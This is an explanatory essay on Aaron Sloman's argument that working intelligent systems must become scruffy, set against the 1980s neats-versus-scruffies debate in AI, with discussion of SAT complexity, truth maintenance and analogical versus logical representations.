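# Aaron Sloman's "Must Intelligent Systems Be Scruffy?" and the Neats versus Scruffies Debate

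## What were the neats and the scruffies arguing about?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) used the labels "neat" and "scruffy", mostly in the 1980s, for two styles of work. Neats build systems on a few general, formally stated principles, so that they can analyse or prove how the systems will behave. Scruffies build systems from many special-purpose methods and pieces of knowledge, and judge them by whether they work. Most of the argument was about how people should do AI, but Aaron Sloman asked whether minds themselves have to be scruffy.

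Sloman came to AI from philosophy. His 1962 Oxford thesis defended Kant's philosophy of mathematics, and he published *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* in 1978. He taught at the University of Sussex and later at Birmingham. In 1989 he and Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, debated neat and scruffy AI at a conference. "Must intelligent systems be scruffy?", Sloman's side of the debate, appeared in 1990 in the conference proceedings, *Evolving knowledge in natural science and artificial intelligence*, edited by Tiles, McKee and Dean.

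### Where the words came from

The labels began as a description of temperaments. In August 1981 Robert Abelson, a social psychologist at Yale, gave an address in Berkeley about a clash within the young discipline of cognitive science. *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science* (Abelson, 1981) describes some researchers as caring most about cognition, which is messy because the world is messy and people have many purposes. Others care most about being scientific, so they isolate small idealised systems that they can model elegantly. An "unnamed but easily guessable colleague" had a theory that neats and scruffies are behind the major clashes in human affairs. Neats want order above all, with no surprises, while scruffies prefer "the rough-and-tumble of life". Abelson saw the same split in art, politics, religion and child-rearing, and admitted to exaggerating only slightly.

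Fifteen years later, people who had been there remembered the coinage differently. In the comp.ai newsgroup thread *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* (Engelson, Hirst and colleagues, 1996), the earliest use one contributor could recall was in a 1987 paper on planning. Drew McDermott of Yale replied that the words were already widely used by then, and that he had always seen Abelson credited with inventing them, around 1980. Marvin Minsky of MIT also pointed to Abelson's paper but could not recall its date. Sloman remembered hearing the talk, and thought Abelson had attributed the distinction to Roger Schank, the AI researcher who was Abelson's main collaborator at Yale. The published proceedings (Cognitive Science Society, 1981) support Sloman's memory fairly well, since they include a paper by him and Abelson's printed address credits a colleague. It is a safe inference that the colleague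 was Schank. Wendy Lehnert, who was a student in the Yale group, credits both men, and adds in *Cognition, Computers, and Car Bombs* that nobody had yet coined "scruffy" in 1975.

In the same newsgroup message, Sloman mentioned the debate with Bundy, whom he remembered as more optimistic about neatness than he was. He also gave the address of an online text that he thought might be a nearly final draft of his chapter.

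### One restaurant, two programs

In a very short story, John goes to a restaurant, orders lobster, pays and leaves. Any reader would say that John ate the lobster, although no sentence mentions eating.

A neat program would get to the answer by deduction. Its designer writes down general axioms in logic, for instance:

- Anyone who orders a thing wants to use it.
- Anyone who pays for a thing has received it.
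- Anyone who wants to use a thing, and has it, uses it unless something prevents this.
- To use food is to eat it.

The program derives from John's payment that he received the lobster, and from his order that he wanted it. From these two conclusions, and given that nothing intervened, it derives that he ate it. This approach is attractive because the reasoning isn't specific to restaurants, and the first three axioms would work equally well for a story about a bookshop. The designer can also ask whether the system is sound, meaning that it derives only what follows from the axioms, and whether it is complete, meaning that it can derive everything that follows. According to the conference abstract *Pluralizing Logics*, neats tended to aim for these properties. One difficulty is the word "unless", because somebody has to specify what counts as prevention. Another is that the second axiom is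 false wherever customers pay in advance.

The usual representative of this approach is John McCarthy of Stanford, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth. In *EP 4.4*, a history of the two camps, Wardrip-Fruin (2008) pairs McCarthy with Schank, who had left Stanford for Yale in 1974.

Schank and Abelson's alternative was the script, a stored sequence of familiar events. The restaurant script has roles (customer, waitress, cashier), props (food, a check) and scenes in which each event makes the next one possible. A program with this script identifies the story as a restaurant visit, matches the ordering and the paying to their places in the sequence, and fills in the eating between them. It does not need to reason about what people want when they order something.

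The Yale group had such a program, SAM, running in 1975. One component analysed the sentences, another applied the script to build a memory of the story, and a set of procedures looked up answers in that memory. Lehnert was unusually frank about what SAM lacked. It had one script, and its vocabulary contained only the words in its two or three stories, which the students had worded to stay within the program's limits. Its only information about lobsters and hamburgers was that they were food.

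Abelson himself joked about a weakness of scripts. A prankish programmer could write a restaurant script in which the customer eats the check and gives the food to the cashier, and the program would accept it. Abelson did not reject scripts for this reason, because he thought they had always rested on strict constraints: causes have effects, people have goals, and nobody steps off an airplane directly into a swimming pool. The Yale group had left these constraints implicit, and he thought the scruffies should now spell them out. If he was right, the two approaches are closer than they look, because a good script relies on something like the neats' axioms, though nobody has written them down.

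### What each side held against the other

McCarthy had made the neat complaint before the labels existed. In June 1973 he was preparing to defend AI against James Lighthill, an applied mathematician whose report had harshly criticized the field. In his notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), he conceded that the biggest weakness of current research was the "look ma, hands" syndrome, the "failure to relate experiments to any kind of theory of intellectual mechanisms". Too many experimenters were satisfied once a computer had done something no machine had done before, and they learned very little beyond whether their program could do its task. McCarthy was criticizing the whole field rather than Schank, but the criticism fits SAM closely. Joseph Weizenbaum, another critic of AI, criticized Schank by name. Wardrip-Fruin quotes his objection that Schank never showed his scheme to be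 more than a set of heuristics that happened to work on certain examples.

The scruffies answered that clean general methods work only on problems small enough to suit them. Abelson's favourite example came from anthropology. In the 1950s, anthropologists found they could describe a society's kinship words exactly by combining a few components, such as sex and generation. They hoped to extend the method to language and culture at large, but discovered that almost nothing except kinship terms and pronouns was so well ordered. Abelson expected people who hoped to understand thought through formal semantics to be disappointed in the same way. He argued that someone who studies the physics of an idealised bat and ball may learn a lot about trajectories but will never find out what an inning is.

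This is a good argument against assuming that an elegant theory must be general, but it is a weaker defence of scruffy programs, because they were toys too. Lehnert recalls telling her students, as her teachers had told her, that robustness could wait, and growing uneasy when there was no progress on any of the problems after five, ten or fifteen years. Neat programs stayed small because their theories covered only small worlds, while scruffy programs stayed small because nobody had put in the rest of the knowledge. In 1981 either side could still believe that only its own obstacle was temporary.

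### Laboratories, teachers and compromises

Sloman associated the neat style of the 1970s with Stanford and the scruffy style with MIT. People at Stanford, inspired by McCarthy and Nils Nilsson, relied on logic, theorem provers and general-purpose planners. At MIT, under Minsky and Seymour Papert, the prevailing idea was that clean, general methods could not work, and that a program needed a lot of knowledge and know-how specific to its subject. Sloman immediately noted two exceptions. Schank, the leading scruffy, came from Stanford, and David Marr, at MIT in the late 1970s, tried to make the study of vision neat, though Sloman thought the attempt did not work out. Wardrip-Fruin also takes his example of toy problems from the lab Sloman calls scruffy, contrasting MIT's programs about children's wooden blocks with Yale's ambitious real-world tasks.

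The neats and scruffies also disagreed about how to teach AI. Bundy's "What Is the Well-Dressed AI Educator Wearing Now?" (*AI Magazine*, Vol. 3 No. 1, 1982) reports on a panel about AI education at the field's main international conference in 1981. The neats on the panel, led by Nilsson, wanted every AI education to include logic and automata theory. The scruffies, whose leaders included Schank, thought this would harm students.

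Nilsson and Bundy both wanted to reconcile the two camps, though from a neat position. In his 1983 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Nilsson said that the field needed both. He argued that programs should hold much of their knowledge as explicit statements in something like logic. Ad hoc structures had their place, but he thought most of them came from the subject matter. On that view, the mess is mainly in what a program knows about, and its reasoning machinery can stay clean.

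Schank had urged AI researchers to build large integrated systems that could complete a real task from beginning to end. Bundy (1983) replied in *The Nature of AI* with a compromise about method. He argued that most AI research is the study of computational techniques, much as applied mathematics is the study of mathematics that can model physical things. Building big programs was one way to find techniques, but on its own it led to "mental chaos". He wanted researchers also to compare techniques explicitly, value negative results, and spend time "teasing out neat techniques from scruffy programs". Bundy later took the neat side against Sloman, but here he accepted scruffy programs as raw material and objected only to researchers stopping once they had built them.

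Derek Partridge and Yorick Wilks offered the scruffies a better defence than Schank had, by asking what programming neatly would require. In *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?* (1986), they described an ideal they called SPIV, for Specify-Prove-Implement-Verify. The programmer first states exactly what the program must do, then proves that the design does it, then writes the code and checks it. This is possible only if someone can define the limits of the problem in advance. In the strict sense they meant, the correct cases must form a decidable set, which means that some procedure can determine whether any given case belongs to it.

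Partridge and Wilks argued that the set of meaningful sentences in a human language has no fixed boundary. However one describes that set, speakers will produce meaningful utterances outside it in everyday life, without special ingenuity. A programmer who waits for a full specification of English will therefore never get one. They also pointed out that nobody could name a useful basic AI program that people trusted because of a proof. Their alternative was RUDE (Run-Understand-Debug-Edit), in which the programmer writes something that runs, studies where it goes wrong, and changes it. The programmer aims at adequate behaviour, since many sentences have no single correct meaning.

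The argument about language is strong but narrower than the acronyms suggest. It shows that nobody can specify the whole task in advance, but parts of the program, such as a theorem prover, might still have full specifications and proofs. Partridge and Wilks granted that a disciplined version of RUDE that yielded reliable, maintainable programs was "not close at hand". Among other things, RUDE still lacked a technique for reversing the disorder that normally builds up in a program as people keep modifying it.

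### Three questions under two labels

The two words were attached to so many disagreements that they could end up with opposite meanings. The *neats vs. scruffies* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, describes neats as building systems that reason the way humans report themselves reasoning, while scruffies don't care whether an algorithm resembles human thought as long as it works. For Abelson, the scruffies were the ones who cared about human cognition. The labels could be useful without a fixed definition if, as Poirier (2025) argues in *Neat Versus Scruffy*, researchers used them to mark out the commitments behind different approaches and to place authority with some of them.

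The labels "neat" and "scruffy" cover at least three questions. The first is whether researchers should begin with a theory and look for the problems it covers, or begin with a hard problem and tidy up later. Abelson, McCarthy and Bundy were mostly arguing about this. The second, which Partridge and Wilks discussed, is whether to build a program by specification and proof or by running and repairing it. The third is what a working mind is like inside, including whether its beliefs agree with one another, and whether it drops a conclusion when the reason for it turns out to be false or keeps it and runs into trouble later.

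The answers need not go together. Someone can hack for years and come out with a clean technique, which is more or less what Bundy recommended. A team can also specify a program completely and prove it correct, but after the program has run for ten years in a changing world, its store of beliefs may be full of old errors and contradictions, because the proof didn't cover the truth of the information it received.

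The question in Sloman's title is about the inside of a working mind. He was closer to the neats in his approach to research than the title suggests. In the 1996 message, he wrote that he liked and wished for neat theories and neat systems, but that there was, alas, "a neat theory to explain why ACTUAL working intelligent systems" must contain a lot of scruffiness. His reasons were that such systems have limited time and computing power, and that the world keeps changing.

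Schank also had a view about what minds are like inside, which is easy to confuse with Sloman's. In *Information Is Surprises*, Schank (1996) calls the mind "a hodge-podge of a range of oddball things" and rejects the idea that intelligence has neat, formal principles. His claim is about what a mind is made of, while Sloman's is about what happens to a mind that has to act before it can check everything it believes. Sloman's claim would apply even to a mind built entirely out of logic. Conversely, a mind could contain many different kinds of parts, each there for a good reason, without its designer having to call it a mess.

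## Why did Sloman think a working intelligent system must become scruffy?

Sloman argued that a mind with limited time can't keep errors out of its beliefs. It can't find most of them by checking, and by the time one causes trouble, the mind has already built other beliefs on it. The 1990 chapter is hard to find today, so anyone assessing the argument has to rely on the summary Sloman posted in 1996.

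In that summary, part of the newsgroup thread by Engelson and colleagues, Sloman gives three reasons why working intelligent systems become scruffy:

- Detecting inconsistencies in a complex store of information is intractable. In other words, it is possible in principle, but the time or memory it needs grows too fast with the size of the store to be practical.
- Errors are inevitable, because the environment is complex, keeps changing, and is only partly visible to the system.
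- When a mistake or inconsistency does come to light, working out exactly what to undo is intractable as well.

Sloman added that the need for speed makes this worse. A system that has to act in real time caches many of its results, storing them so that it need not work them out again. One mistaken theory or observation can therefore leave many wrong items scattered around the system, which can only deal with them piecemeal, as they cause trouble. He concluded that people face "steadily growing scruffiness throughout much of one's life", and that intelligent robots will too.

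### Finding a contradiction

A robot that delivers medicines in a hospital might have a store of 40 basic statements that can each be true or false, such as "Lift B is working" and "The pharmacy is on the second floor". (This example is not Sloman's.) Rules connect the statements, such as "If lift B is not working, the trolley must use the ramp". The store is consistent if at least one assignment of true or false to the 40 statements satisfies every rule.

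The crudest test is to try every combination. For 40 statements there are $2^{40}$ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that checks a billion a second needs about 18 minutes. For 100 statements the same computer needs about $4 \times 10^{13}$ years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Cherniak (1988) imagined a computer that checks each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it had been running since the Big Bang, it would not have finished checking the combinations for 138 independent statements. Cherniak estimated very roughly that a human mind contains three million items.

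Some methods are faster than the crudest test. Theorists usually study a standard version of the problem called 3-SAT, in which each rule lists at most three alternatives and at least one of them must hold. In August 2026, the fastest known method took about $1.307^n$ steps for $n$ statements, according to the open-problem page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. Ignoring overheads, that cuts the time for 100 statements from 40 trillion years to about seven minutes. But 1,000 statements would still take about $10^{116}$ steps, so the faster method only raises the number of statements at which checking becomes infeasible.

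Those figures are for the worst case, and real problems often have structure that a program can exploit. According to MIT's lecture notes *SAT Algorithms* (2020), programs often solve such problems very efficiently in practice, though some practical cases still take exponential time. Sloman's argument requires the stores of intelligent systems to contain hard cases fairly often, but he gives no evidence in his summary that they do.

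A designer can also make consistency easier to check by restricting what the robot can represent. If every rule has the form "if these things hold, so does that" or "these things cannot all hold together", a program can check even a large store quickly. But the robot can then no longer store "either the pharmacist or the night nurse has the key". In a richer language such as ordinary predicate logic, where statements can be about all or some members of a group, no algorithm can settle every question of consistency. Alonzo Church proved this in the 1930s. When Cherniak wrote about what the result meant for philosophers' picture of an ideally rational agent, he was surprised to find no earlier discussion of it.

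The robot could also split its 100 statements into ten groups of ten and check each group separately, which would require trying only 10,240 combinations in all. But it would then miss any contradiction between groups, such as one between its statements about lifts and those about delivery times. Cherniak thought that compartments in human belief were useful because they keep errors from spreading. He also thought a designer could separate them only so far, because what we believe about one subject so often bears on another.

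A hidden contradiction may matter less than one would think, even though classical logic lets a reasoner derive anything from a single contradiction. From "the lift works" one can infer "the lift works or the hospital is on fire", and then from "the lift does not work" one can infer that the hospital is on fire. Some logicians have designed logics that block this inference, and Cherniak pointed out that real minds get similar protection by not drawing every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. Either way, the robot can carry on working, but it is still scruffy because it has two beliefs that cannot both be true.

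### What the 2026 refutation changed

The theory behind Sloman's first premise has changed since he wrote. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. NP, which includes P, is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, because a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every other problem in the class.

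Most theorists think that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives two main reasons for the belief: many people have looked for a method and failed, and finding one would make everything in NP easy. The post says that neither reason is a proof.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger conjecture. It held that for some constant $c$ greater than zero, every method for 3-SAT needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of statements. An internal Claude model found the core of it on October 16 without human input. Fortnow explains the OpenAI result in Computational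 Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time is

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

so that as $n$ grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of $n$.

Sloman's premise can no longer be defended by arguing that checking must take exponential time. But Sloman wrote only that the task was intractable, and the new running time still grows faster than any polynomial. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow notes that P versus NP is still open and predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the method used by practical solvers.

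The discovery doesn't help the hospital robot either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than trying every combination unless a problem has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about $2^{266}$ atoms.

### Errors that no check can catch

Even a perfect consistency checker would not make the robot's beliefs true. Suppose the robot misreads a sign and stores "The pharmacy is in room 214" when the pharmacy is in room 314. If none of its other beliefs concern the pharmacy's location, the false belief is consistent with them. The same happens if the robot reads the sign correctly but the pharmacy moves overnight.

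The robot can reduce the damage by storing observations rather than conclusions. "At 9:02 the camera read 214" stays true even if the pharmacy moves, provided the camera did read that. The robot can also attach probabilities to its beliefs. But to deliver anything, it has to decide where the pharmacy is now, and that conclusion can be wrong. This is the hardest of Sloman's three premises to dispute, and the only one describing a problem that a faster computer would not help solve.

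### Deciding what to undo

The robot arrives at room 214 and finds shelves of bed linen. Three of its beliefs now conflict: that the pharmacy is in room 214, that this is room 214, and that this room is not the pharmacy. Any two could be true together, so it needs to give up only one, which it can do in three ways. If it has ten separate conflicts of this kind, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, ways to restore consistency without giving up more beliefs than necessary, and logic alone provides no basis for choosing among them.

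If the conflicts are independent, the task is easier than the number makes it look, because the robot can settle them one at a time and compare thirty options in all. The task is harder when conflicts overlap. For example, the belief that the robot's position sensor works might play a part in six of them. Giving up that belief would resolve all six, but it would also cast doubt on everything else the sensor has reported. The robot then has to compare combinations of repairs, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

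AI researchers developed truth maintenance, which records which beliefs rest on which others, to deal with part of this problem. When the robot infers that its morning round takes twelve minutes, it stores links from that conclusion to its beliefs about the pharmacy's location and the speed of the lift. If it later drops its belief about the location, it follows the links and withdraws every conclusion that has no other support. This takes fairly little computation, since the robot need not follow any link more than once.

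This answers half of Sloman's third premise well. Once the robot knows which belief was wrong, truth maintenance can clear up the consequences, but the robot can't tell from the links which belief was wrong. A more ambitious version, assumption-based truth maintenance, records the sets of assumptions that would support each belief, so the system can compare possible repairs without redoing its reasoning. Since $n$ assumptions can form $2^n$ combinations, those records can become unmanageable. Bundy knew this line of work well. The University of Edinburgh's list of his publications includes several papers, written with Liu and others between 1992 and 1996, that relate it to his own method for reasoning about uncertainty.

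### Caching and the growth of disorder

Caching turns a single error into many. Before the robot reaches room 214, it has used the wrong location to plan routes, estimate times and decide when to charge its battery, and it has stored the results because it doesn't have time to work them out again on every trip. Truth maintenance would help if the robot kept a record of the reasons for each cached result. But the robot caches results to save time, and keeping those records up to date uses up some of the time saved, so a robot in a hurry has a reason to store results without them.

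Sloman concluded that disorder grows, which is a stronger claim than that some will always remain. Suppose that 20 new errors enter the store each day, and that each existing error has a one per cent chance per day of causing trouble, which leads the robot to correct it. The number of errors rises at first but levels off at 2,000, because the robot is then correcting 20 a day, as many as enter.

For the disorder to keep growing, errors must arise at an increasing rate, or the robot must become worse at removing them. Caching gives some reason to expect both. As the store grows, each wrong belief can affect more conclusions, and many of those will go unused for long periods, so their errors will not be exposed. Repairs can also introduce errors, and Cherniak cites studies of software which found that corrections tend to be significantly more error-prone than the original code. However, a designer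 can give every cached result an expiry date, so that the robot discards old conclusions whether or not they have caused trouble. Continued growth is therefore plausible, but it depends on how quickly errors arise and are removed, and it does not follow from the three premises alone.

Sloman made one exception, for infinitely fast brains and computers. An infinitely fast robot would not need to cache anything, because it could work out each conclusion from its evidence when it needed it, and it could check its whole store for contradictions instantly. It would still sometimes misread signs, but its mistakes would not accumulate in stored conclusions. If its store were written in predicate logic, the robot would have to be literally infinitely fast, because checking some such stores would mean completing an endless search.

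This exception keeps Sloman out of an argument about whether the definition of intelligence should include limited resources. Pei Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes his disagreement with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter on this question. Wang's definition includes limited resources. Legg and Hutter think it should not, because if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Sloman can accept either view, because his claim is about actual working systems, which all have limited speed.

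He also suggested, less cautiously, that growing disorder is one reason why people are not immortal. He thought it was easier to make new individuals occasionally, with relatively little accumulated disorder, than to keep patching the old ones. This is only a guess about biology, and it can't be the main explanation of death, since plants die too. It is more convincing as a remark about engineering, since programmers sometimes abandon an old program they can no longer repair safely and write a new one.

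Sloman's "neat theory" of scruffiness is neat in that it derives a general conclusion from a few general premises, but it isn't a proof. The claims about intractability concern the worst case, the claim about errors is an observation about the world, and the conclusion that scruffiness grows steadily needs facts about how quickly real systems make and correct mistakes.

### Bundy's more hopeful view

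Bundy's writing from the period shows the kind of neatness he was hopeful about. In *What kind of field is AI?*, Bundy (1990) complained that AI suffered from a "methodological malaise". When he was programme chairman of a major conference, more than half of the papers had referees who disagreed about whether to accept them. Programs typically worked on the example in the thesis and failed on others. A paper about an expert system for diagnosing bee diseases might describe the diseases at length but reveal little about the program except that it used rules.

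Bundy's remedy was to judge the study of computational techniques, which he now called basic AI, separately from applied AI, which builds products, and cognitive science, which models real minds. He proposed five criteria for a technique:

- clarity: a researcher can describe it precisely without reference to any particular program
- power: it works efficiently on a wide range of problems
- parsimony: other things being equal, the simpler technique is better
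- completeness: the work is finished, and the technique covers what its inventor meant it to cover
- correctness: it behaves as it should

As in 1983, he expected researchers to extract such techniques from scruffy programs. In his example, a researcher finds that a trial-and-error program suggests new Chinese recipes by matching ingredients against an existing list, in an improvised way that suits only cookery. The researcher then writes a general and more robust version, which Bundy called a rational reconstruction, and studies its properties, including how much computing it needs.

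Sloman could have agreed with all of this, because Bundy's criteria were for techniques, while Sloman was making a claim about real minds and working robots. An algorithm for truth maintenance might meet all five criteria while running inside a robot with thousands of false beliefs. Bundy held that asking whether a technique is true makes no more sense than asking whether internal combustion is true, though one can ask whether a theory in cognitive science accurately describes real minds.

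Bundy's later research comes closer to a real disagreement. In Troy Astarte's interview *Professor Alan Bundy CBE* (2020), he said that being told nobody could possibly automate something was "like a red rag to a bull", and he described his work on how a program could automatically repair a faulty representation. The GALILEO project took its cases from the history of physics, including the discoveries of latent heat and dark matter, where a theory's predictions had failed to match observations. His team looked for common patterns in how physicists had changed their theories, and he believed they had found some general lessons. He had since moved on to methods that would work in many fields, partly because so much information on the web is full of errors.

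So Bundy assumed that errors would get in and worked on how to repair them. The general problem is intractable, but a method that fails in the worst case may still repair most of the faults that actually occur. Physics is an easier case, however, because a physical theory is fairly compact and physicists can spend decades deciding how to change it, whereas the hospital robot with its trolley of medicines has only a few minutes.

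The two men largely agreed about theories of intelligence, since both wanted neat ones. Their remaining disagreement was about systems, and it was one of degree. For the hospital robot, they disagreed about how much of the mess a good repair method could clear up while the robot was still working.

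## Can a mixture of representations and mechanisms be designed on principle?

Sloman thought so, and he had been making the case since 1971. He held that different tasks call for different representations and mechanisms, and that a designer can work out which task needs which. The bibliography *Publications of Aaron Sloman* lists a 1985 paper, "Why we need many knowledge representation formalisms", whose title states half of this view. His argument from limited resources doesn't help a designer choose what to build a mind from, because it applies whatever the mind is made of.

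### Sentences and maps

In 1969 McCarthy, the leading neat, and Patrick Hayes wrote that they wanted a program to decide what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a strategy would achieve its goal. Sloman (1971), in *Interactions between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that their idea of a formal language was too narrow, because it covered logic and programming languages but seemed to leave out maps, diagrams and models.

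Sloman called the logical kind of representation Fregean, after the logician Gottlob Frege, who analysed much of language as the application of functions to arguments. In "the brother of the wife of Tom", the function "the wife of" applies to Tom and gives his wife, and "the brother of" applies to her and gives her brother. The phrase contains the word "Tom", although Tom is not part of the man it refers to. Its structure matches the steps for finding that man, not how he is put together.

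In an analogical representation, parts stand for parts of the thing represented, and the properties and relations of those parts stand for properties and relations in the thing. Dots on a map stand for towns, and the London dot is above the Brighton dot because London is north of Brighton, so the map needs no symbol for "north of". The correspondence can be complicated. In a perspective drawing, a higher position on the page can mean higher up or further away. A list of people's names in order of height is also an analogical representation, even though it isn't a picture.

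One of Sloman's examples is a dog that can see food on the other side of a fence. In coordinates added here for illustration, the dog is at (0, 0), the food is at (10, 0), and a straight fence runs from (5, −3) to (5, 3). A planner with a drawing can join the dog to the food with a straight line, detect that the line crosses the fence, and bend the middle of the line sideways until it clears the end of the fence. Each small bend changes the route only slightly, so the planner can always determine which way to push.

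A planner that uses sentences stores the three positions as statements, along with a rule that a route fails if any point of it lies on the fence. The straight route goes through (5, 0), so it fails. A route with a corner at (5, 4) works, because both legs meet the line of the fence only at height 4, and the fence stops at 3. This is easy to prove once someone has suggested the corner, but the rule doesn't help the planner find it. A programmer can fix that by making the planner try (5, 1), (5, 2), (5, 3) and (5, 4) in turn. The order of the numbers then guides the search much as bending the line did. Sloman pointed out that an analogical structure can be imposed on a Fregean system in ways like this.

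He thought analogical representations had other practical advantages. "The largest prime number" is a grammatical phrase that refers to nothing, but pictures of impossible objects are harder to produce, so a search through pictures should waste less effort. Maps are also easy to update. If a map shows fifty movable objects and one moves, the planner shifts one dot. If the planner instead stored a separate sentence for the distance between each pair, it would have to change 49 sentences.

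Two-dimensional representations are less general than logic. The same rules of logic apply to politics, music and chemistry, but nobody could easily devise one two-dimensional system for all three. Even in the hospital, a floor plan with a single mark for the key has to show it in one place, so it can't record that either the pharmacist or the night nurse has it.

### When a diagram proves something

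Most analytical philosophers at the time thought that diagrams only helped people find proofs. On this view, the diagrams in Euclid's geometry are irrelevant to whether his theorems follow, and a proper proof would not use them.

Sloman answered by examining the definition of logical validity. An inference between sentences is valid when their structure and the rules that give them meaning make it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A computer can test for this by checking the form of the sentences, but validity is a fact about what they mean, so Sloman thought the definition could also cover other representations. The inference from representations $R_1, R_2, \ldots, R_n$ to $R_c$ is valid if their structure and the rules for interpreting them make it impossible for $R_1, \ldots, R_n$ all to represent something that $R_c$ does not represent.

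Sloman's simplest example uses circles to represent groups of people in a room. In the first diagram, the circle for men is inside the circle for students. In the second, the circles for students and redheads are completely separate. In the third, the circles for men and redheads are separate. Whether each diagram is correct depends on who is in the room, but if the first two are correct, the third must be too, because a circle inside the students' circle can't overlap one that is wholly outside it. The logical proof reaches the same conclusion, since a red-haired man would have to be a student, and no student has red hair.

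This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that only sentences can support a valid inference. It is less help to someone deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar diagram. For example, a triangle on paper may happen to have two equal sides, and a careless reader may assume that all triangles do. Sloman admitted that he had not explained how far such patterns of inference generalise, or how people discover their limits. He distinguished valid proofs from rigorous ones, which also state the rules that make each step valid. He accepted that people understood few systems outside logic well enough to give rigorous proofs in them.

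### What Sloman took back

Four years later, in *Afterthoughts on Analogical Representations*, Sloman withdrew his suggestion that AI researchers were neglecting analogical representations. He called it "just wrong", since any intelligent programmer makes the order of items in a program's memory match a real order when that is useful.

Hayes had also pointed out that it doesn't matter how a programmer implements an analogical representation as long as it works. A program can store an image as a grid in which neighbouring cells stand for neighbouring points. It can also store the grid as a set of sentences that give the value at each pair of coordinates, and with a good index it can still step from neighbour to neighbour. Sloman therefore accepted that suitably organised Fregean representations could provide all the benefits of analogical ones, but he did not accept that this made analogical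 representations unnecessary, because the program would still be using one made of sentences.

Sloman also gave a case where an analogical method is the wrong choice. Someone starts in room A and moves back and forth between rooms A and B, and the problem is to work out where they are after 377 moves. A program could simulate every move, but it is better to notice that an odd number of moves always ends in room B. Sloman concluded that the field needed detailed analysis of when simulation helps, rather than his own "vague general exhortations".

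This retreat improved his position. In 1971 he could sound like an advocate for diagrams, but after 1975 he asked which representation suits which problem, with logic as one of the candidates. Sloman (1995), in *Musings on the roles of logical and non-logical representations in intelligence*, still criticised the attempt to base AI on logic while defending logic for its power and generality.

### From requirements to an architecture

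Besides a good set of representations, a mind needs a way to decide when to use each one and what to do when two processes compete for control. Sloman (1996) took up this larger problem in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* He proposed that designers start from a niche, meaning a set of requirements and constraints, and then ask which designs could satisfy it and what drawbacks each would have. He did not expect a single right answer, since biology has produced many successful designs.

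For a human-like agent the requirements include external tasks, such as finding food, and internal ones, such as choosing between goals and detecting inconsistencies. Sloman suggested that they call for three kinds of process, all running at the same time:

- Reactive processes respond as soon as their triggering conditions occur, unless another reaction blocks them. They are fast, but they can't compare possible actions in advance.
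- Deliberative processes build possible plans in a temporary memory and compare them before the agent acts.
- Meta-management monitors and redirects the agent's own deliberation, for example when it has spent too long on a problem it can't solve.

Deliberation lets an agent handle situations for which it has no ready response. With twenty possible actions at each of ten steps, there are $20^{10}$ possible plans, or about ten trillion. Trying them out in the world would be slow and often dangerous, so it is better to reject most of them in thought. Deliberation is a scarce resource because one general mechanism has to serve many tasks in turn, which is one reason to have another mechanism manage it.

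Suppose the hospital robot is rolling along a corridor, planning a way round a broken lift, when a child runs in front of the trolley. (The example is not Sloman's, but the mechanisms are.) An always-on alarm that uses fast pattern recognition stops the wheels before the robot has considered any alternatives. The deliberative process then sets aside the lift problem and compares waiting with going round the child. Meanwhile the battery monitor produces a new goal to recharge, but an attention filter keeps it from interrupting because the battery will last another hour and the child is more urgent.

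Later the alarm stops the trolley four times in one morning because of a flapping curtain. Meta-management has a record of these interruptions, and it can make the alarm less able to interrupt planning or have the robot retrain it. A crude pattern detector is fast because it ignores most of the evidence, so it will sometimes raise false alarms or miss a child. If meta-management makes the alarm too hard to trigger, the robot gets more planning done but becomes more dangerous.

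Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argued that it is often simpler to give each class of situation its own module, with a separate module that controls when to switch, than to write one controller for them all. Without that switching module, every module needs extra code to check whether it should still be in control and, if not, which of the others should take over. A designer who added an eleventh module to such a system might have to revise the other ten.

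A mixture is principled when each part is there to meet a requirement the designer has stated, and the designer can explain the part's trade-offs and how it connects to the rest. The robot's floor plan meets the need to find new routes quickly. It is poor at recording uncertainty about the key, so the robot also stores sentences, and some procedure has to carry information between the two. If the designer can't explain why the floor plan is there, or what happens when it conflicts with the sentences, the mixture isn't principled.

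Even a principled mixture can add to the disorder through the connections between its representations. If the robot corrects the pharmacy's location on its floor plan but not in the matching sentence, its two records will conflict, a fault that a robot with a single record could not have. A good design can reduce this risk, but keeping the records consistent takes time.

Sloman left open whether requirements always divide up neatly enough for this method. Researchers had used simulated evolution to produce neural networks that controlled robots successfully but seemed impossible to understand. He compared these networks to old software that had grown for years without discipline. If human intelligence is like that throughout, a designer could not match its parts to requirements one by one. Sloman hoped that even then the design would make sense at a higher level of description.

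### Minsky's case for diversity

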